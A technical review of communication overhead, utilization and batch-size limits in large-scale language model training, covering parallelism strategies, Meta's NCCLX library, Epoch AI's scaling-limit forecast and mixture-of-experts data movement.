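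MFU can also rise from one chip generation to the next. In a smaller test, it was lower on V100s than on A100s because the older chip lacked some hardware features and well-optimized software. A comparison made soon after a chip's release may therefore understate the MFU that the chip can eventually reach.

### Adding chips with the same work for each

When Fernandez and colleagues went from 128 to 2,048 H100s with constant work per chip, throughput per chip fell 37% but power per chip fell only 6%, so the system processed a third fewer tokens per joule. They call exposed communication unavoidable beyond 128 chips.

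That conclusion applies to sharded data parallelism on its own. Adding tensor parallelism at 2,048 chips raised throughput by 52.6% and power by only 30 watts per chip. Each chip then ran at about 96% of its speed in the 128-chip run (0.63 × 1.53 ≈ 0.96), so nearly all of the 37% loss came from how the work was divided.

If four chips share each layer, the gathering operations link 512 chips instead of 2,048, and each chip needs only a quarter of the weights. The exchanges that tensor parallelism adds stay on the scale-up network. When Fernandez and colleagues split the model over more than eight chips, and so over more than one server, exposed communication rose sharply.

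Earlier studies had recommended splitting a model as little as memory allowed, but they had tested ordinary data parallelism, which did not depend on rings to exchange data.

Batch size also limits this kind of scaling. With 8,192 tokens per chip, 2,048 chips process 16.8 million tokens per step. Meta used a batch of that size for Llama 3 405B, which is 58 times as large as the 7-billion-parameter model in the test. Once the batch reaches the critical batch size, adding chips means dividing a fixed amount of work among more of them.

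The losses are harder to avoid when the batch size is fixed. MFU fell below 15% in the test with only 32 texts per batch, but that was an extreme case. Fernandez and colleagues also tested models of 7 and 70 billion parameters at scales closer to real training runs. Going from 512 to 2,048 chips lowered MFU by more than 30%, so four times as many chips trained the models at most 2.8 times as fast.

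Exposed communication also grew with model size among models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, even with the best division of work for each. Longer texts make communication easier to hide, because a chip does more arithmetic with the same weights. But text length also affects what the model learns from each step, so developers can't choose it for speed alone.

### Communication shares on other clusters

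Companies rarely publish how much of their training time goes to communication. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, obtained traces from a partner company that was training five unnamed models on 384 to 1,664 chips. Communication took up to 20%, 27%, 53%, 43% and 55% of the time for the five models.

Those are the highest values for each model, and the study does not separate communication that overlapped with arithmetic from communication that did not. A faster network might therefore save much less than 55%. *NIXT* (Jia, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites 20–40% as common for distributed training.

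Neither range is clearly higher than in the previous decade. On several servers of V100s in 2018, Coleman and colleagues found communication shares of 35–71%, also without separating out overlap. The models and networks differed, so the comparison cannot establish a trend, but it does not support the idea that communication's share has risen steadily as chips have become faster.

The amount of data sent is also a poor guide to how long sending it takes. In three language models of 39 to 145 billion parameters, Li, Liu and colleagues found that tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99% of the traffic. When Jia and colleagues recorded traffic for NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B on 2,048 H100s, 70.4% of the bytes travelled between servers. The two studies used different models and divided the work differently, and they may not have counted the same exchanges.

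In training Llama 3 405B, tensor parallelism accounted for over 90% of the bytes sent but little more than half of the estimated communication time. Calculated from the formulas for tensor and data parallelism, each chip's traffic per step was about 237 GB within its server for tensor parallelism and about 19 GB of gradients and updated weights between servers for data parallelism. The scale-up links within a server are nine times as fast as the links between servers, so the first exchange would take about 0.5 seconds and the second about 0.4.

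### A benchmark on European supercomputers

Raffi and colleagues compared five ways of dividing the work on several supercomputers, with up to 2,400 chips. Their program carries out real exchanges over the network but simulates the arithmetic by pausing for as long as the calculations would take at the peak speed in the chip's data sheet. The shares below count only the time a chip spends waiting for an exchange.

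| Division of work | Model | Share of time communicating | Share of ideal speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | image model | often over 70% at larger scales | under 50% in some cases, on 64 chips |
| Sharded data parallelism, in groups of 8 | 7–8 billion parameters | under 10% | mostly 80–95% |
| Data and pipeline parallelism, some with tensor or expert parallelism | 7–70 billion parameters | mostly 30–50% | mostly 80–95%, about 75% on one system |

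The simulation overstates communication's share of training time because real chips do not reach their peak speed. On one server with AMD chips, real training took about 2.5 times as long as the simulation. If arithmetic takes 2.5 times as long and the waiting stays the same, a communication share of 70% becomes 48%. The real share would be lower still, because more of the exchange can overlap with the slower arithmetic.

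Idle time in the pipeline probably explains much of the 30–50% in the last row. Raffi and colleagues used 8 stages and 16 micro-batches, which under the simple schedule leaves chips idle for 7/23, or 30%, of the time. Their program counts the full length of any exchange that blocks a chip, so it may count time spent waiting for the previous stage to finish as communication. A faster network would not shorten that wait. Idle time would also explain how the systems kept 80–95% of the ideal speed-up despite such a high share, since adding more copies of the model does not increase the idle fraction.

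The low figure for sharded data parallelism is consistent with Fernandez and colleagues' 37% loss, because Raffi and colleagues gathered weights only within groups of eight chips, while the groups in the earlier study grew to 2,048. Each chip probably also had far more computation to do during the exchange. Judging by the message sizes, the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens. With a batch of 16 texts, each chip would have processed about 131,000 tokens, 16 times as many as in Fernandez and colleagues' test.

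Two of the supercomputers also allow a comparison between chip generations. Leonardo, in Italy, has A100s, and JUPITER, in Germany, has chips of the H100's generation, which are rated 3.2 times as fast and have twice the scale-out bandwidth. JUPITER processed about twice as much data per second as Leonardo however the work was divided, close to the factor of 2.2 that Fernandez and colleagues measured in real training.

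Raffi and colleagues also simulated a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. With plain data parallelism on 32 to 64 chips, communication took about 20% of the time, and the rack achieved 80–85% of the ideal speed-up. The study lists the rack's speed as 360,000 TFLOP/s, or 5,000 per chip, which appears to be the rating for matrices that are half zeros. If the simulation used that figure, it assumed arithmetic at twice the chips' maximum speed for ordinary training, and so overstated communication's share of the time even more than it did for the other systems.

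### What large training runs achieve

MFU reflects all losses together, so it is a useful check on these shares. The table covers large runs with dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights. Its figures exclude arithmetic that chips repeated to save memory.

| Model | Chips | TFLOP/s per chip | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters (Narayanan and colleagues, 2021) | 3,072 A100s | 122 | 39% |
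| 530 billion parameters (Korthikanti and colleagues, 2022) | 2,240 A100s | 169 | 54% |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 8,192 H100s | 430 | 43% |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100s | 400 | 41% |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 4,096 GH200s | about 304 | about 31% |

From the better A100 run to Llama 3, speed per chip rose by a factor of about 2.4, again less than the 3.2-fold rise in rated peak speed. But Llama 3 also ran on about seven times as many chips. Its MFU was still 41%, only two percentage points lower than on a cluster half the size. If communication had become the main use of time at that scale, MFU would have been far lower and the drop much larger. Idle time in the pipeline could explain most of the drop.

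Apertus is an open Swiss language model trained on the Alps supercomputer. The GH200 chips in Alps have the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but only 25 GB/s of scale-out bandwidth each, half as much as in Meta's cluster. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports 723 tokens per second per chip and about 80% of the ideal speed-up on 4,096 chips with a fixed batch of 16.8 million tokens. At 6 × 70 billion operations per token, that rate is about 304 TFLOP/s per chip, or 31% of the peak.

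Spreading the work over 4,096 chips explains only a small part of the gap to 100% MFU. If 723 tokens per second is 80% of the speed per chip on the smallest cluster tested, which had 32 chips, each chip in that cluster processed about 900 tokens per second, an MFU of 38%.

Coles and colleagues nevertheless describe a "communication wall" that became the main bottleneck once training was stable. Much of it came from delays and software faults:

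- The chips exchanged gradients in blocks that were too small, so the team made the blocks larger.
- On a congested network, short control messages got stuck behind bulk data. Engineers traced this to a communication library that put them in the wrong traffic class, and corrected it.
- Incompatible versions of two communication libraries made exchanges unstable until the team settled on a tested combination.

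They also regrouped the model's layers to keep the pipeline busier, which increased traffic but raised throughput. The chips had reached their maximum power draw, and slowing the memory to run the arithmetic units faster produced more tokens per second. This shows that arithmetic was still a major limit, because faster arithmetic units would have made little difference if the chips had spent most of their time waiting for the network.

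### Meta's library for more than 100,000 chips

For Llama 4, Meta built a network that connects more than 100,000 chips in several nearby buildings. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that, compared with a message within a rack, a message takes 7 times as long to reach another rack in the same zone, 15 times as long to reach another zone and 30 times as long to reach another building.

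Meta therefore places processors closest together when their exchanges are hardest to overlap with computation. Tensor parallelism uses the fastest links, followed by pipeline and expert parallelism, and sharded and plain data parallelism can run over the longest distances.

The way NVIDIA's standard communication library moves data worsened the slowdown from long distances. The library copies data into a buffer on the sending chip, sends it in small chunks, and copies it again on the receiving chip. Small chunks suit short links, but a link that carries 50 GB/s with a delay of 30 microseconds needs 1.5 MB in transit to stay full. The library's chunks were 128 to 512 KB, so such a link can be partly idle unless several chunks are in transit at once. The copying also uses some of the chip's processing units and memory bandwidth, so communication slows arithmetic even when the two overlap.

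Meta's replacement, NCCLX, sends data directly from the memory where the model keeps it. This made transfers 1.09 to 2.7 times as fast for the medium-sized messages typical of pipeline parallelism. However, the network then receives much larger messages at once, which can cause congestion, so NCCLX limits the data in transit on each connection. The limit is higher for distant chips than for near ones.

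Meta also changed how chips exchange data. For gathering weights, it replaced rings with a scheme in which the amount of data each chip holds doubles in every round. With 4,096 chips, a ring needs 4,095 rounds, while the new scheme needs 12. For tensor parallelism, chips start multiplying the first pieces of data while the rest are still arriving. In a test on one server, this overlap made the combined arithmetic and communication 1.57 times as fast.

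At the outermost level, Meta now divides the cluster into groups of about 4,000 chips, and each group holds a complete copy of the model, whereas previously one copy was sharded over the whole cluster. Chips gather weights only within their own group, and the groups exchange only gradients, once per step. When a chip fails, only its group has to stop, and the others can continue.

Compared with NVIDIA's library, NCCLX shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12% and made starting a job on 96,000 chips up to 11 times as fast. In the best case, communication had therefore taken up at least 12% of step time, including both waiting and slowed arithmetic, since NCCLX did not completely eliminate either. Si and colleagues report neither MFU nor the remaining share of exposed communication, so their results show that synchronous training works on about 100,000 chips, but not how much of the chips'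 arithmetic capacity it uses.

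## The forecast of a limit to efficient scaling, 2024–2026

Published results from clusters of up to 100,000 chips do not show where efficient scaling ends, so estimates of the limit depend on calculation. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a training run could be if it had to finish within three months and keep its chips busy. For H100s, they put the limit at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in total, which their abstract rounds to 10²⁸. The largest run known at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, in which Epoch AI, Erdil's research organization, summarizes the work.

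The forecast counts a run as efficient if its MFU stays above 80% of what a single chip can sustain. It is optimistic in assuming that chips never fail and that most communication overlaps perfectly with arithmetic.

### Why a deadline leaves each chip less to do

Training a model economically takes about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. A model with N parameters then needs 20N tokens and 6N FLOP for each of them:

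$$C = 6N \times 20N = 120N^2$$

A model ten times as large therefore takes 100 times as much computation, and 100 times as many chips to finish in the same time. But with the same batch size, each training step involves only ten times as much arithmetic, so each chip does a tenth as much work per step.

The next table compares Llama 3 with a run at the predicted limit, assuming that each chip still averages 400 TFLOP/s and that the batch grows as it does in the forecast.

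| | Llama 3 405B | Run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | 13 trillion |
| H100s | 16,384 | 6.3 million |
| Tokens per step | 16.8 million | 27 million |
| Tokens per step for each chip | 1,024 | 4 |
| Length of a step | 6 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

In the simplified version of the forecast, the limit grows with the square of the training time, so a six-month run could be four times as large as a three-month run. Epoch AI considers much longer runs unlikely, because the hardware and methods would be out of date by the end.

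### Where bandwidth runs out

The chips can share the extra work only by cutting each matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. Multiplying two square matrices with s rows and columns takes s³ multiplications, but the chip only has to read or write 3s² numbers. Halving s cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so the chip does half as much arithmetic for each number it moves. On an H100, s must be about 900 before the arithmetic takes as long as the memory traffic.

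Pipelining splits the work into even smaller pieces. The best schedule that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered has no idle time, but it needs about two micro-batches per stage. With L layers and one layer per stage, each copy of the model must split its tokens into about 2L micro-batches, and each chip must read all its weights again for every micro-batch.

Suppose a chip needs at least a d × d block of weights and b tokens at a time to stay busy. The pipeline has L stages, each layer can split into N/(2Ld²) pieces, and a batch of B tokens can feed B/(2Lb) copies of the model. Multiplying the three gives the largest number of chips that can work efficiently:

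$$K = \frac{BN}{4L\,d^2\,b}$$

K grows in proportion to N, while the number of chips needed to meet the deadline grows with N², so above some model size the deadline requires more chips than the model can keep busy.

The minimum sizes follow from the chip's compute-to-bandwidth ratios. If F is its peak speed, W its network bandwidth and M its memory bandwidth, then

$$d = \frac{4}{3}\cdot\frac{F}{W}, \qquad b = 2\cdot\frac{F}{M}$$

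The first condition keeps tensor-parallel communication from taking longer than the arithmetic. The second does the same for reading and writing the running sum of the gradients. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treated a server of eight chips as one large chip, because the links between servers are the tightest constraint. For H100s, d is then about 26,000 and b about 590. With a batch of 4 million tokens and 100 layers, the limit is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Their fuller simulation, which searched for the fastest way to divide the work and let batch and depth grow with the model, gave the same figure.

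If t is the training time, the largest efficient run grows as

$$C_{\max} \propto \left(\frac{tB}{L}\right)^2 \left(\frac{W^2 M}{F^2}\right)^2$$

This explains why the A100's limit, 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, is higher than the H100's. A run needs fewer chips if they are faster, but each chip needs a larger piece of work to stay busy, and the second effect is stronger. From the A100 to the H100, F rose by a factor of 3.2, W by 2 and M by about 2.2, which multiplies the limit by about 0.7. This factor would be lower if the comparison used the later A100, which has faster memory, instead of an early one.

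The simulation also covered improvements to the H100 that nobody has built.

| Hardware | Where efficient scaling ends |
|---|---|
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Scale-up speed between any number of chips | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Delays cut to a tenth and unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Either change alone raises the limit by a factor of 5 to 20, while the two together raise it by a factor of about 2,500, because delays become the bottleneck once the network is fast enough, and vice versa.

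### The latency limit

Bandwidth limits make a larger run wasteful but not impossible, since adding chips also adds bandwidth and the cluster still gets faster. Latency sets a stricter limit, because extra chips cannot shorten operations that must happen one after another.

With 20N tokens and a batch of B, training takes 20N/B steps, so each step can last at most tB/(20N). In the simplified model, each layer has two matrix multiplications that must follow one another, in both the forward and the backward pass. If each takes at least a time τ, a step takes at least 4Lτ. The run can meet its deadline only if

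$$4L\tau \leq \frac{tB}{20N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \leq \frac{tB}{80\,L\,\tau}$$

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used 9 microseconds for τ. They measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, however small the matrices were, and allowed a similar time for the network. Epoch AI works the formula with 120 layers, a batch of 4 million tokens and three months, or 7.9 million seconds:

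$$N \leq \frac{7.9\times10^{6} \times 4\times10^{6}}{80 \times 120 \times 9\times10^{-6}} \approx 3.7\times10^{14}$$

That is about 370 trillion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion. The rounded figure corresponds to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Training would take nearly two billion steps of just over 4 milliseconds each.

Most chips would be idle most of the time in such a run. Keeping the pipeline full makes the shortest possible step three times as long, so the largest possible model is a third of the size and training it takes a ninth of the computation. Latency would therefore begin to reduce utilization at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

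These delays hardly matter today. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a typical multiplication in the training of Falcon-180B, a large model from 2023, took about a millisecond, roughly 100 times as long as the delay they assumed. But Epoch AI expects latency to be the hardest limit to raise, because since 2017 it has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware.

### How large a batch can usefully be

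Both limits grow with the square of B/L, so a batch ten times as large would allow a run 100 times as large. No other assumption in the forecast is both as influential and as uncertain as the batch size.

A larger batch gives a more precise gradient, but only up to a point. OpenAI researchers described the trade-off in 2018 with a curve. Suppose a model could reach a given loss (prediction error) with as few as D_min tokens if it took very many steps, or in as few as S_min steps if it used very large batches. In practice it needs D tokens and S steps, where

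$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{D}{D_{\min}}-1\right)=1$$

The critical batch size is D_min/S_min. The cost of other batch sizes follows from the curve.

| Batch ÷ critical batch | Tokens ÷ minimum | Steps ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.2 |

Training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum amount of data, and therefore twice the arithmetic. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* uses a stricter definition, the batch size at which training needs 20% more data than with a small batch. On this curve, that is about a fifth of the critical batch size under the first definition, so figures from studies that use different definitions are not directly comparable.

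The critical batch grows during training. At first, the model's errors are so large that a few examples are enough to show how its weights should change. As the errors become subtler, it takes more examples to distinguish them from chance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch grows in inverse proportion to the part of the loss that training can still remove. They inferred from Hoffmann and colleagues' results that the critical batch grows with the sixth root of computation, or the cube root of the number of tokens.

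*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* appeared a few days before the forecast and found faster growth. It describes training models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters with many batch sizes and counting the steps each needed to reach a target loss. When larger models trained on the same amount of data, their critical batch barely changed. When a 302-million-parameter model trained on more data, its critical batch grew with roughly the square root of the number of tokens:

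$$B_{\text{crit}} = c \cdot D^{0.47}$$

Later papers differ on the constant c. Epoch AI gives 17.75, while *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) give 22.91. The two numbers probably come from different fits in the same study. Its formula for models that grow along with their data converts to about 17.7, while Bergsma and colleagues attribute 22.91 to the 302-million-parameter model. For 20 trillion tokens, the critical batch is 32 million tokens with 17.75 and 41 million with 22.91, about twice the batch Meta used for Llama 3.

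### Tests of the batch-size laws

The largest run behind that law used about 25 billion tokens, so applying the law to 20 trillion means extrapolating by a factor of 800. A run at the predicted limit would use 260 trillion tokens.

Bergsma and colleagues, at the chip maker Cerebras, tested the law with a different architecture, dataset and training schedule. They trained hundreds of mostly small models, the largest with 3.3 billion parameters, on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of loss against data and used it to estimate how much data the model would need to reach a target loss. The critical batch size again depended on the amount of data, D, rather than the size of the model. It grew as D to the power 0.46 in the smaller runs and about 0.5 when they included all of them. This agreement is the best evidence that growth near the square root isn't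 specific to one setup.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size at different points within a run. They took saved copies of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. The critical batch size was the largest that did not noticeably raise the loss. For both models, it was close to zero at the start of the run, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 texts of 4,096 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens.

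Merrill and colleagues are unsure whether this pattern is compatible with square-root growth. The average over a run can keep rising for a while after the critical batch levels off, but not indefinitely. If 16.8 million tokens were a lasting ceiling, the batch would be smaller than the 27 million that even the cautious forecast assumes at its limit, and efficient scaling would end sooner. But the measurements came from one family of models and depended on how much extra loss the researchers chose to tolerate, so they don't establish a ceiling.

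The same study found that a common shortcut, estimating the critical batch from how much gradients vary between examples, gave values several orders of magnitude too low. The curve of steps against data came from the same 2018 theory, but Bergsma and colleagues found that it fitted their measurements fairly well except at very small batches.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, argue that the curve does not apply to runs that keep the learning rate constant until near the end, a schedule many developers now use. In their tests, small batches needed less data to reach a moderately low loss, as the curve predicts, but larger batches needed less data to reach a very low loss. They propose two other quantities, the smallest batch that can reach a given loss and the batch that reaches it with the least data. Both increase as training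 progresses.

Zhou and colleagues used the same learning rate for batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens, which weakens these tests. Small batches give noisier gradients, so a rate that suits large batches may keep training with small ones from settling at a low loss. Tuning the rate for each batch size, as most of the other studies did, might have removed much of the effect.

In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) fitted a formula in which the loss depends separately on model size, batch size and number of steps. For a given amount of data D, the batch size with the lowest loss grows as D to the power 0.57 and does not depend on model size. This optimal batch size is a different quantity from the critical batch size, which allows some loss of efficiency to reduce the number of steps. Schaipp also found that batch sizes within a range of about a factor of four waste at most 5%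 of the computation.

The next table extrapolates the published laws to two amounts of data. The row for Bergsma and colleagues assumes texts of 2,048 tokens.

| Law | Grows as | 20 trillion tokens | 260 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast's main assumption | D^0.33 | 11 million | 27 million |
| Critical batch, constant 17.75 | D^0.47 | 32 million | 106 million |
| Critical batch, constant 22.91 | D^0.47 | 41 million | 137 million |
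| Optimal batch, Bergsma and colleagues | D^0.38 | 8 million | 21 million |
| Optimal batch, Schaipp | D^0.57 | 23 million | 96 million |
| Optimal batch, DeepSeek (2024) | D^0.69 | 122 million | 710 million |

The optimal batch should be smaller than the critical one, so the law from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and the critical-batch law can't both hold at this scale. DeepSeek fitted its law to total computation rather than to data. Bergsma and colleagues found that a law based on computation works only if the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed, so the very large batches in the last row are hard to rely on.

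The optimizer may matter as much as the amount of data. Most of these studies used Adam or its variant AdamW, the usual choice for language models. Schaipp cites evidence that a newer optimizer, Muon, tolerates larger batches. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a test of another method on 10.4 billion tokens, for which the critical-batch law gives a critical batch of 0.9 to 1.2 million tokens. Raising the batch from 256,000 to 2 million tokens changed the lowest loss by only 0.004. Training on a sixth less data would raise the loss by about 0.03, according to a formula that Schaipp quotes. That single test suggests the law may be too strict for some training methods, but it doesn't show how the critical batch grows with data.

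### What larger batches and shallower models would change

The forecast is extremely sensitive to these laws. With 20 tokens per parameter, the amount of data grows with the square root of computation C, so all three assumptions that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph or Epoch AI simulated can be written as powers of C.

| Batch size grows as | Source of the assumption | Where utilization begins to fall |
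|---|---|---|
| C^0.17 | Theory of the remaining loss | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| C^0.24 | Critical-batch law, D^0.47 | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| C^0.33 | DeepSeek's law | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

The tests since 2024 favour the middle row, though none was close to the necessary scale. If that row is right, the predicted fall comes at 150 times as much compute, far more than anyone could afford at 2024 prices. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that even 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at the rental price of an H100 in September 2024. If the original limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is right instead, it could matter in practice, because a run of that size would cost about 50 billion dollars at the same price and 400 TFLOP/s per chip.

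Developers could also exceed the critical batch size on purpose. MFU would stay high, because it counts all the arithmetic the model does on its training data, whether or not the extra data are useful. A run at the critical batch size in the 2018 sense would use twice as many tokens as necessary, so half of its arithmetic would be wasted without lowering MFU.

Enlarging the batch during training can save steps without raising the loss. Merrill and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 608 billion tokens, starting with 1,024 texts per step and doubling the batch after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. After a short final phase of training, the model had taken 43% fewer steps than one trained with a constant small batch, and its loss was slightly lower. Using the largest batch from the beginning saved 75% of the steps but gave a slightly higher loss than either of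 the other two methods.

Making models shallower would have the same effect as enlarging the batch. In the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained, the number of layers grew in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.27. By this rule, a model of Llama 3's size would have about 120 layers, and one with 13 trillion parameters about 300. For every tenfold increase in parameters, the number of layers grows by a factor of 1.9, and in the forecast's main version the batch grows by a factor of 2.2. The effects of these increases nearly cancel, which is why the simplified formula could keep both fixed.

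If depth stayed at 100 layers and the batch still grew with the sixth root of computation, the simplified formula would put the bandwidth limit at about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a shift about as large as the one the D^0.47 law produces in the simulation. Wider layers also have larger matrices, which are easier to divide. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* reports that making a small model wider or deeper had the same effect on its critical batch, so a wide, shallow model would probably not need smaller batches. The main unknown is how much quality such a model would lose. Hoffmann and colleagues did not test whether their choice of depth was best, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on the question.

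Using more data per parameter can shorten or lengthen training, depending on what limits the speed of each step. Bergsma and colleagues found that a small model trained on extra data can reach a given loss sooner than a larger one, because more data allow a larger batch. This assumes that the time per step is proportional to the model's size. Near the latency limit, the number of steps and layers matters more than the amount of arithmetic, so a large model trained on relatively little data would finish sooner. Epoch AI considers this an unlikely solution because such a model uses computation inefficiently.

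### The timetable so far

Epoch AI expected the largest runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years, around late 2027. Its own figures imply a date between the second half of 2028 and early 2029, because growing from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 4 to 5 times per year takes about four years.

Leading developers rarely publish the size of their runs, so there is no reliable public record to compare with this timetable. If growth continued at the same rate for two years, the largest run of late 2026 would use about 10²⁷ FLOP. The last column below gives the number of H100s that would complete each run in three months at 400 TFLOP/s each.

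| Run | Total FLOP | H100s for three months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, 54 days on 16,384 chips | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 |
| Largest known run in 2024 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 |
| Three months on 100,000 H100s | 3 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 |
| Earlier growth continued to late 2026 | about 10²⁷ | 320,000 |
| Predicted fall in utilization | 2 × 10²⁸ | 6.3 million |
| Predicted fall with the D^0.47 law | 3 × 10³⁰ | 950 million |

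The prediction therefore remains untested. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP is a twentieth of the size at which utilization is forecast to drop, so a high MFU today is consistent with both the forecast and a much higher limit. A sharp fall in MFU well below 10²⁸ FLOP would suggest that the forecast was too optimistic, but Llama 3's small loss between 8,192 and 16,384 chips does not indicate such a fall.

Nobody is likely to test the H100 figure directly, because a run that large would use newer chips. For racks of 72 Rubins, the simplified formula gives a bandwidth limit of about 8 × 10³¹ FLOP, so latency would become the first obstacle, at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. These limits are probably too high, because the formula treats a whole rack as one chip and ignores delays and traffic inside it. In the simulation, connecting any number of H100s at scale-up speed raised the limit only to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is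 still 400 times the estimate for late 2026. All of these limits assume that every chip synchronizes at every step.

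## Mixture-of-experts models, 2024–2026

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its experts for each token, so developers can add weights without adding arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it on one token takes less than a tenth of the arithmetic needed for Llama 3 405B, a dense model. Data movement falls by much less, and nearly every layer requires an additional exchange of data between processors.

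### Less arithmetic, but just as many weights

The chips still have to store and update every weight. At 16 bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 10.7 TB, which requires the memory of at least 134 H100s. The chips also have to exchange gradients for every weight, because the tokens in a batch together use all the experts.

In a dense model, the number of weights cancels out of the ratio between gradient exchange and arithmetic. Here it doesn't, because the exchange depends on all the weights and the arithmetic only on the active ones:

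$$\frac{T_{\text{communication}}}{T_{\text{arithmetic}}} = \frac{4N_{\text{total}}/W}{6N_{\text{active}}B/F} = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{F}{WB}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{total}}}{N_{\text{active}}}$$

DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many weights as it uses per token, so each copy of the model must process 18 times as many tokens per step as a dense model on the same hardware to hide the exchange behind computation. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion per token, the factor is 33.

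Very large batches make up for some of this. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the batch for V4-Pro grew to 94.4 million tokens, more than five times Llama 3's. The critical-batch law gives about half that, 40 to 52 million, for the model's 33 trillion training tokens. But the law comes from far smaller models, and DeepSeek trained most of the weights with Muon, an optimizer that may tolerate larger batches.

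Fully sharded data parallelism works poorly for mixture-of-experts models because chips gather all the weights for each micro-batch, including those of experts that will process very few tokens. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found that training slowed as they added experts, although the useful work per token hardly changed. The team, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, switched to a system in which each chip keeps its part of the model in place and exchanges gradients once per step.

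### One token's path through a layer

Expert parallelism avoids moving the experts by moving the tokens instead. DeepSeek-V3 spreads the 256 experts of each layer over 64 chips, four to a chip. A token arrives at the layer as a list of 7,168 numbers and goes through four stages:

1. **Routing.** A small matrix, the router, scores all 256 experts for this token and picks the best eight.
2. **Dispatch.** The chip sorts its tokens by destination and sends copies to the chips that hold the chosen experts. This is the first all-to-all exchange.
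3. **Expert computation.** Each chip runs its four experts on all the tokens that have arrived from the 64 chips.
4. **Combination.** A second all-to-all returns the results to the token's original chip, and the software adds them up, weighted by the router's scores.

The backward pass needs two more exchanges, for a total of four per layer.

Pooling tokens from many chips also makes the arithmetic more efficient. If one chip had all 256 experts and 4,096 tokens, each expert would get an average of 128 tokens. On an H100, each expert needs about 300 tokens before the multiplication takes as long as reading the expert's weights from memory. If 64 chips pool their tokens, each expert gets about 8,192.

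*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report by NVIDIA on its training software, gives the amount that each chip sends in one exchange. For T tokens per chip, K experts per token, width h and EP chips sharing the experts, it is

$$V = T \cdot K \cdot h \cdot \frac{EP-1}{EP}$$

numbers. The fraction at the end leaves out tokens whose expert happens to be on their own chip. With 4,096 tokens, 8 experts per token, a width of 7,168 and 64 chips, each chip sends 231 million numbers, or 462 MB at 16 bits each. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 layers with experts, so one forward pass involves 116 such exchanges.

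A developer can double the total number of experts without adding to this traffic, as long as each token still goes to eight of them. Going from 8 chips to 64 raises the volume by only an eighth. But on H100s, eight chips can exchange everything within one server, while with 64 chips, eight ninths of the traffic has to go between servers.

### Servers and racks

NVIDIA timed the exchanges on H100s and on GB200s, Blackwell chips that share a scale-up network in racks of 72. The table shows how long one dispatch of 4,096 tokens took for a layer with DeepSeek-V3's width and number of experts. HybridEP, NVIDIA's exchange software, sends a token to another server only once, even if several of its chosen experts are there.

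| Chips sharing the experts | H100, standard | H100, HybridEP | GB200, standard | GB200, HybridEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.3 ms | 0.7 ms | 0.7 ms | 0.4 ms |
| 16 | 5.8 ms | 1.5 ms | 0.7 ms | 0.6 ms |
| 32 | 8.1 ms | 3.1 ms | 0.8 ms | 0.6 ms |
| 64 | 9.2 ms | 4.6 ms | 0.9 ms | 0.7 ms |

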